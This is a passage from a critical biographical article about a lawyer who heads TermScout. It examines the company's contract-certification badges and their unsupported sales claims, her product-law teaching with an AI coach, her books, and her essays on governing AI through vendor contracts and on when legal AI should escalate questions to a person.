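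But applying the same rules to everyone doesn't make the rules strict. TermScout decides how much each term counts and which terms are Deal Breakers, advised by lawyers on its own council, and no outside audit of the scoring seems to have been published. When the company was selling certification under Hanson, Artificial Lawyer's *TermScout* (2022) observed that the badge only works for people who trust the analysis, which is still true. A sensible buyer would treat a TrustMark report as a well-organized summary that the vendor commissioned, and check the terms that matter most.

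### Claims of faster sales

TermScout sells certification mainly as a way to close deals sooner. In 2022 the company said its ratings would cut contract negotiations by 30–40%. Its product page has since quoted the general counsel of Freshworks, a software company, who reported a 40% reduction in sales negotiations, and the head of sales at Xactly, another software company, who reported an 80% reduction in sales cycle times. TermScout's directory entry at Stanford CodeX, the center where Mack is a fellow, lists a reduction in review time of "up to 50%".

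Like Parley Pro's 40%, these figures come without supporting data. Even if they are accurate, they don't show that the badge saved the time, because a vendor that wants certification may first make its contract friendlier to customers, and a friendlier contract should need less negotiation anyway. A vendor could test the badge's effect by sending the same contract to similar buyers, showing the badge to a random half of them, and comparing how long the two groups took to sign.

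It is easier to believe the more modest claim that TermScout's ratings help a buyer decide where its lawyers should spend their time. A vice president at the data-storage company NetApp says in a testimonial that its lawyers use the ratings to see which vendors will need long negotiations. This use doesn't require anyone to accept a contract unread.

### New kinds of certification

Under Mack, TermScout has extended certification to more kinds of contract. In October 2025 it launched a version for nondisclosure agreements, short contracts in which companies promise to keep each other's information secret (TermScout, 2025). These suit certification because companies sign many of them and the terms vary little.

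On May 5, 2026, TermScout (2026) announced an interactive TrustMark, which a vendor places next to its terms online. It shows the contract's rank against the market, any Deal Breakers and a comparison with similar contracts. According to the announcement, buyers can understand these signals "in seconds", and Mack said that trust shouldn't be something they have to interpret. These claims fit poorly with TermScout's own advice that the badge does not replace a buyer's legal review. A quick look may be all the review that makes sense for a cheap subscription, but it is clearly not enough for an expensive system that will hold medical records.

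TermScout also certifies AI terms, which relates to Mack's argument that vendors' contracts shape AI governance before regulators do. Only a vendor whose main contract already qualifies for a TrustMark can apply. TermScout's *TrustMark™ for AI Contracts* lists criteria that cover restrictions on use, how the vendor uses and keeps customer data, who owns that data, and notice of security breaches. A reviewer can look for these in a contract, but other criteria are vaguer, such as a commitment to "ongoing conversations around best practices", which would require almost nothing of a vendor.

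The vendor must also show compliance with applicable AI laws. Mack went further in *The AI Deal Bottleneck*, telling companies that TermScout helps with regulatory readiness by ensuring that their commitments align with frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act. But TermScout's methodology excludes confirming legal compliance unless a particular review expressly includes it. A review of the contract alone wouldn't reveal whether the vendor's product breaks the Act, even if the contract promises everything the Act requires.

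On June 4, 2026, TermScout launched Private TrustMark for contracts that companies don't publish, such as negotiated deals and reseller agreements (TermScout, 2026). Spencer Lasley, the vice president of product, said customers were already using the analysis on such contracts. For example, a company can have an AI vendor's contract checked before signing it. In that case, the company that pays for the check also relies on the result, as in 2021, so the objection about sellers paying no longer applies.

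The objection is stronger when a vendor also uses private certification to reassure buyers. According to TermScout's *Can you get TrustMark™ certification without publishing your contract?*, the vendor decides what to share and can say that a contract has passed while keeping the text confidential. Buyers will see their own contract before they sign it, but until then they can't check the findings against the text.

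On August 11, 2026, the Contract Signals Community (2026), a professional group that TermScout hosts, announced the company's next certification, a course of 18 lessons and a final quiz for anyone who works with contracts. It requires no legal training. Participants learn to judge how a contract's terms compare with the market and which terms may slow a deal down. They don't have to buy TermScout's software, though the course uses Certify and TrustMark as examples.

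## Teaching, the Stanford fellowship, and books and columns on law and AI

Mack has taught and written alongside her other jobs, usually about whatever she was working on at the time. Her blockchain books grew out of her work at Quantstamp, and since taking over TermScout she has written mostly about AI, contracts and what companies will still need lawyers for.

### CodeX and three projects

At CodeX, lawyers, computer scientists and entrepreneurs work on legal technology, and founders present their work. *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (Stanford CodeX, 2026) describes a March 2026 group meeting at which Elliot Katz presented Mixus, a service that lets lawyers email a task to an AI agent and get back work such as a redlined contract. The group then discussed attorney-client privilege and the danger that lawyers would approve the agent's work without reading it.

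Mack was a fellow by January 2024, when her author's note at Above the Law mentioned the position. Stanford gives no start date, and its page on Mack lists her as a "CodeX Affiliate" in the heading but as a fellow in the biography. The biography reads like text she supplied, so the heading may better reflect how Stanford classes her now. Either way, the position isn't a full-time research job, since she has held it while running TermScout.

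Her subject at CodeX is "digital professionals", the biography's term for AI systems that do part of the work of a lawyer or mediator. Two of the three it names are Virtual Gabby and Product Law Coach. Virtual Gabby is an AI mediator that helps separated parents settle disputes and write a parenting plan. Product Law Coach teaches law students and in-house lawyers to manage the legal risks of a new product.

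ESI Flow is meant to help lawyers negotiate how to search for electronic records in a lawsuit. Each side in an American case normally has to hand over relevant emails, messages and files, which lawyers call electronically stored information, or ESI. The two sides first negotiate whose accounts to search, for which dates and with which keywords.

UC Law SF describes all three as early-stage ventures that Mack leads. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of Virtual Gabby or ESI Flow, or figures on how many people use them. This lack of evidence matters more for Virtual Gabby because a good human mediator watches for signs that one parent is afraid of the other, and software that missed those signs could help a bully get a signed agreement.

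### Teaching product law

Mack has at least tried the coach in her own classroom. She lectures on product law at Berkeley Law and is an adjunct (part-time) professor at UC Law San Francisco. At both schools she teaches the work of product counsel, the lawyers who advise the teams that design and build a company's products. If a team wants its app to track users' locations, for example, product counsel might suggest tracking them only while the app is open. That change is easier to make in the first week than after the app is finished.

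The San Francisco course uses simulated exercises and guest speakers to teach students how to work with and persuade engineers, designers and product managers, according to UC Law SF's catalog entry, *Product Counseling*. Adrienne Go, a product and regulatory lawyer with more than 20 years of practice, also teaches it. Go and Mack wrote the main textbook, according to UC Law SF's *Adrienne Go*.

Mack taught the course in the fall of 2025 and had her students use the coach, by then called Frankie. In *What We Learned When Law Students Worked Alongside an AI Coach*, Mack (2026) reported that students stayed more engaged when Frankie asked questions and let them try an answer before it gave feedback. They became frustrated when it lectured or repeated itself, even if its legal guidance was sound. Checklists helped at first but later felt constraining. Students preferred a few detailed scenarios,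 with missing facts and colleagues who pushed back, to a long series of multiple-choice questions. Some of the more advanced students wanted less guidance and more debate.

Anyone designing a teaching tool could use these observations, but they are weak evidence that Frankie teaches judgment. Mack taught the course, leads the venture behind the coach and wrote up the results. She doesn't say how many students took part, and she had no comparison group without Frankie.

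A month later, Mack made stronger claims in Above the Law's *AI Didn't Replace Legal Judgment. It Exposed How Little We Teach It* (2026), where she wrote of "learning gains" and said that what students learned carried over from one scenario to another. The only numerical measures she mentioned were session times and completion rates, and she gave no figures for either. Those measures show how long students kept working, but a student may take longer because the exercise is absorbing or because it is confusing. She also didn't tell readers that she leads Product Law Hub, the venture that ran the pilots.

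A better test would randomly assign half a class to a version of Frankie that asks questions and the other half to a version that gives answers. All the students would then write advice on a new problem without Frankie, and outside lawyers would grade it without knowing which version each student had used.

### The books on legal operations and product counsel

In early 2024 Mack's author's notes announced three books for that year. Two of them appeared, one apparently under a new title.

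The first was *Legal Operations in the Age of AI and Data*, which Mack edited with Humira Noorestani and MbaMemme Onwudiwe. Legal operations is the business side of legal work, including budgets, software, outside firms and who does what. The editors launched the book at Harvard Law School on April 9, 2024, according to Bar and Bench's *Four lawyers from India contribute to book on Legal Operations and AI* (2024). It is for law firms and company legal departments. Its central idea is a "LegalOps 2.0 Framework", in which they use AI and data analysis to manage their own operations, starting with a clear picture of what they already have. Practice Source's *Globe Law Business New Title Coming Soon* introduces the idea with the word "nervocitement", a mixture of nervousness and excitement.

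A Law Gazette reviewer gave *Legal Operations in the Age of AI and Data* (Globe Law and Business, 2024) three stars out of five and thought its stated aims would suit the trailer for a Hollywood blockbuster. The book has more than 40 articles by different writers, and the publisher gives its length as 400 pages. The articles therefore average under ten pages each, which is enough for practical tips but leaves little room for evidence.

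The second book is the course textbook, *Product Counsel: Advise, Innovate, and Inspire*, which the same publisher, Globe Law and Business, brought out later in 2024. Mack had announced a book called *The Rise of Product Lawyers*, with a subtitle promising a framework for advising clients "throughout the product lifecycle". UC Law SF still lists that title among her books, but it is probably the same work, since the contents list of *Product Counsel* includes an overview of the product lifecycle and a set of framework tools. Sections headed "Be a trusted partner" and "Drive the business" sum up Mack and Go's view that a lawyer should help get the product built as well as point out what could go wrong with it.

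That attitude has a risk, because a lawyer judged by how well the business does may find it harder to tell a team to stop. In-house lawyers have always had this problem, and it is worse for those who sit with the product team every day.

The American Bar Association was due to publish the third book, *Visual IQ for Lawyers*, in 2024. UC Law SF still calls it forthcoming on a page that names Mack as TermScout's chief executive, so the book had not appeared by April 2025.

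Mack is also Generative AI Editor of the MIT Computational Law Report, an online publication on law and computing. She had the title by January 2024. Her biographies often include it but never describe what she has edited.

### From pictures to AI

Mack's column at Above the Law began in 2017 as a series of pictures called "Notes to My (Legal) Self". In *Defining Success*, she introduced it as a column "that looks at the legal world through pictures". She later reused the name for one of her ventures.

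She wrote more conventional pieces for ACC Docket, the magazine of the in-house lawyers' association, about working at fast-growing companies and the legal side of 3D printing. An early article on AI describes a legal department that was using it to help employees find guidance on immigration and travel. The article describes contracts and e-discovery, the search for evidence in electronic files, as "probably the next logical areas to explore". Mack has since built or sold products for both.

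In her columns at Above the Law, Mack moved on to careers and legal software. Mack (2022) advised aspiring product counsel to be collaborative and persistent. In later columns, listed on her author page there, she advised lawyers to identify a clear use case before buying AI and argued that legal software should complement people rather than replace them. By 2026 she was publishing several essays a month, nearly all on AI.

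Some of these essays also advertise products. In *From Boilerplate to Architecture* (Above the Law, 2026), Mack argued that AI had broken up the traditional intellectual-property indemnity, the clause in which a software vendor promises to cover a customer's losses if someone sues over copied material. One promise used to be enough, but with AI the copying might lie in the model's training data, in what the customer typed in or in the output, and vendors won't accept the same responsibility for all of these. Contracts now deal with them separately, often outside the indemnity clause. Mack's advice to ask where each risk ends up is sound. She closes by directing readers to a "Contract Trust Report", a TermScout product.

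### The case for governing AI by contract

Mack made her broadest argument about AI in an essay for Above the Law on June 8, 2026. Organizations publish principles and policies that state their intentions on responsible AI, she wrote, but they make the real decisions in their contracts with vendors. Those contracts determine who may use data to train a model, who is responsible for the model's outputs, what evidence the vendor must provide about how it behaves, and when the customer can suspend the service or leave.

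Mack thinks the clause on training rights matters most. For years lawyers concentrated on general data clauses, which typically cover how a vendor stores and protects a customer's data and when the vendor must delete it. She thinks these are no longer enough, because many contracts treat "use", "train" and "fine-tune" as synonyms.

Suppose a retailer hires an AI vendor to answer emails from shoppers. The vendor has to process the emails to write replies, but it might also use them to improve a model that serves only this retailer, or to train one that it sells to everybody, including the retailer's competitors. A clause allowing the vendor to use data "to provide and improve the services" could cover all three uses, though the retailer may think it has agreed only to the first. Mack argues that a retailer that signs such a clause has given away something valuable without either side discussing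 it.

Mack doesn't spell out another reason to separate training from other uses. A vendor can delete a stored email when the contract ends, but it can't easily remove what a model has learned from it. Models memorize only some of their training data, so Venable's law-firm guide, *Contracting for AI Model Training* (2026), is too broad when it warns that they typically memorize training data and can reproduce it. Still, even one leaked price list could hurt the retailer.

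Mack proposes defining input, training and output separately and attaching an explicit permission to each. She also wants customers to rely less on promises and more on things they can check, such as logs, audits and rights that take effect when a system misbehaves. This is the most practical part of the essay, because a vendor's promise not to train on the retailer's emails gives little protection if the retailer can't find out whether the vendor broke it.

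She overstates the contrast with policies, though. "Contracts define what actually happens", she wrote, but a contract mostly defines what one side can demand if the other breaks it. Policies also cover much that vendor contracts don't, such as whether employees may paste client files into a chatbot or managers may let software decide whom to fire. An organization that builds its own AI tools may need policies more than contracts.

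Four days after Mack's essay, Rattigan (2026) made nearly the same case in *AI Governance Is Not Just a Policy Problem*. Mack ended by saying that AI governance "has already moved", and Rattigan wrote that it "has moved into the agreement". The version on Data Privacy and Security Insider (*AI Governance Is Not Just a Policy Problem*, 2026) also draws the same distinctions between uses of data as Mack's essay, in much the same words. Mack's and Rattigan's pieces are too alike to count as independent support for each other.

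### Who writes the contract

Mack's argument works best for customers that can negotiate. Many can't, because the vendor writes the contract and offers it on standard terms. Mack (2025) had herself warned entertainment lawyers, in *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts*, that AI vendors' contracts often limit the vendor's liability, expand its rights over data and shift risk to the customer. If AI is governed through contracts, this suggests that vendors set many of the rules.

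McCabe (2026) spent twenty years negotiating technology deals at IBM, Accenture and Genpact. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe agrees with Mack that contracts are settling the most consequential legal questions in AI markets, but is much less comfortable with this. American copyright law protects expression and deliberately leaves useful systems and methods unowned so that competitors can build on them. McCabe argues that what a model learns belongs with those systems and methods, because the model's weights, the numbers inside it, make it work but cannot be read like a book.

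According to McCabe, vendors get similar ownership by contract. They narrowly define which outputs belong to the customer, treat learning as an internal function of the service, keep every right the contract doesn't mention and forbid customers to use the service to build a competitor. If the retailer's emails make the model better, the vendor keeps the improvement. McCabe wants courts to look harder at such contracts before enforcing terms that give a vendor exclusive control over something no one can own under copyright law, but not to throw the contracts out.

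Mack's advice to spell out training rights would help by making this bargain explicit. But a retailer that fully understands the clause may still have to accept it if every vendor offers the same one.

People outside the contract are even worse off. The shoppers who wrote the emails didn't sign anything with the AI vendor. In American law, someone outside a contract can normally enforce it only if the parties meant it to benefit that person, and software contracts often expressly exclude benefits to anyone else. A job applicant whom an AI tool wrongly rejects is in the same position. The employer may have negotiated a right to audit the tool for bias, but the applicant can't use that right and probably doesn't know it exists.

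Contracts can still protect outsiders indirectly. If the retailer forbids training on its emails, its shoppers benefit too, and a very large customer, such as a government, may get a vendor to change its terms for everyone. But this only works when the customer wants what the outsiders want. If training on shoppers' emails makes the service cheaper for the retailer and better for the vendor, neither has much reason to object. Privacy and discrimination laws exist largely for such cases, and they apply regardless of what the two companies have agreed.

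Mack also has a commercial interest in the argument, since TermScout sells certification of AI terms. Her posts on TermScout's blog, such as "Key Considerations in AI-Related Contracts (and How to TrustMark™ Them)", make similar points and lead readers to its products. Her reasoning about training rights stands on its own, but her interest gives more reason to doubt her claim in the June essay that more detailed contracts close deals faster, because that is TermScout's sales pitch and she gives no figures for it. She also doesn't say how many contracts separate training from other uses, though TermScout analyzes vendors' contracts and is well placed to count them.

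### When legal AI should ask a person

In her August 2026 essay "Legal AI Needs An Escalation Layer", on her author page at Above the Law, Mack argues that the legal profession has taught AI to answer and must now teach it "when an answer is not enough". An escalation layer is the part of a system that passes a question to a person instead of answering it.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) develop a similar idea in more detail in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*. They point out that an AI system can cite a real case and still be wrong, because the case comes from another state, is out of date or doesn't support the claim. They want developers to test whether the law cited supports each important statement. When it doesn't, a good system might narrow its answer, ask for a missing fact, correct a mistaken assumption in the question, warn the user or decline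 to answer. Passing the question to a lawyer would be a natural next step.

It is hard to decide when a system should escalate a question to a person. If it escalates only when its confidence is low, it will miss high-confidence mistakes, which are the most dangerous. If it escalates too often, busy lawyers will learn to click "approve" without checking. Mixus, which presented at CodeX, blocks certain outputs until a person signs off, and the worry about rubber-stamping came up there too. Kennedy (2026), in *The Real Legal AI Risk Is in the Handoffs*, adds that a human in the loop is no safeguard if that person doesn't know "which loop they're currently standing in". A lawyer who receives an escalated question needs to know what the system has already done and why it stopped. It may be safer to escalate by subject as well as by confidence, so that any question about firing someone or missing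 a court deadline goes to a person regardless of the confidence level.

Several of Mack's other August essays are about legal judgment, and each takes up a remark by another lawyer. One is titled "Matthew Thomas Is Right: Good Legal Judgment Can't Be Automated". She explains what she means by judgment most clearly in another essay for Above the Law. "Correctness is input", she wrote. "Judgment is deciding what to do." The essay recalls a product meeting from her in-house years. Engineering wanted to move fast, marketing was already preparing the launch, and the law was unclear. The people involved needed help deciding whether to go ahead, add safeguards or wait, not a lecture on the law.

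Mack worries that young lawyers will lose the chance to learn this, because AI now does the repetitive work through which they used to develop instincts. She already sees people accept the first plausible answer. She hopes that AI can also speed up the learning by running simulations and making experienced lawyers' reasoning visible. The essay ends with an invitation to join the early-access list for Frankie.

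In Above the Law's *Why Legal AI Needs Mentors, Not Models* (2026), Mack makes the stronger claim that judgment "cannot be automated without being diminished". She supports it with the classroom pilot, but the pilot was about how students learn, not whether an AI system could give good advice itself. Its results even count against her claim. Mack reports that students got better at weighing tradeoffs when Frankie showed them how, and a program that can demonstrate the skill can already do some of the weighing itself. A better reason to keep a person in charge of such decisions is that somebody has to answer for the risk if the product goes wrong.
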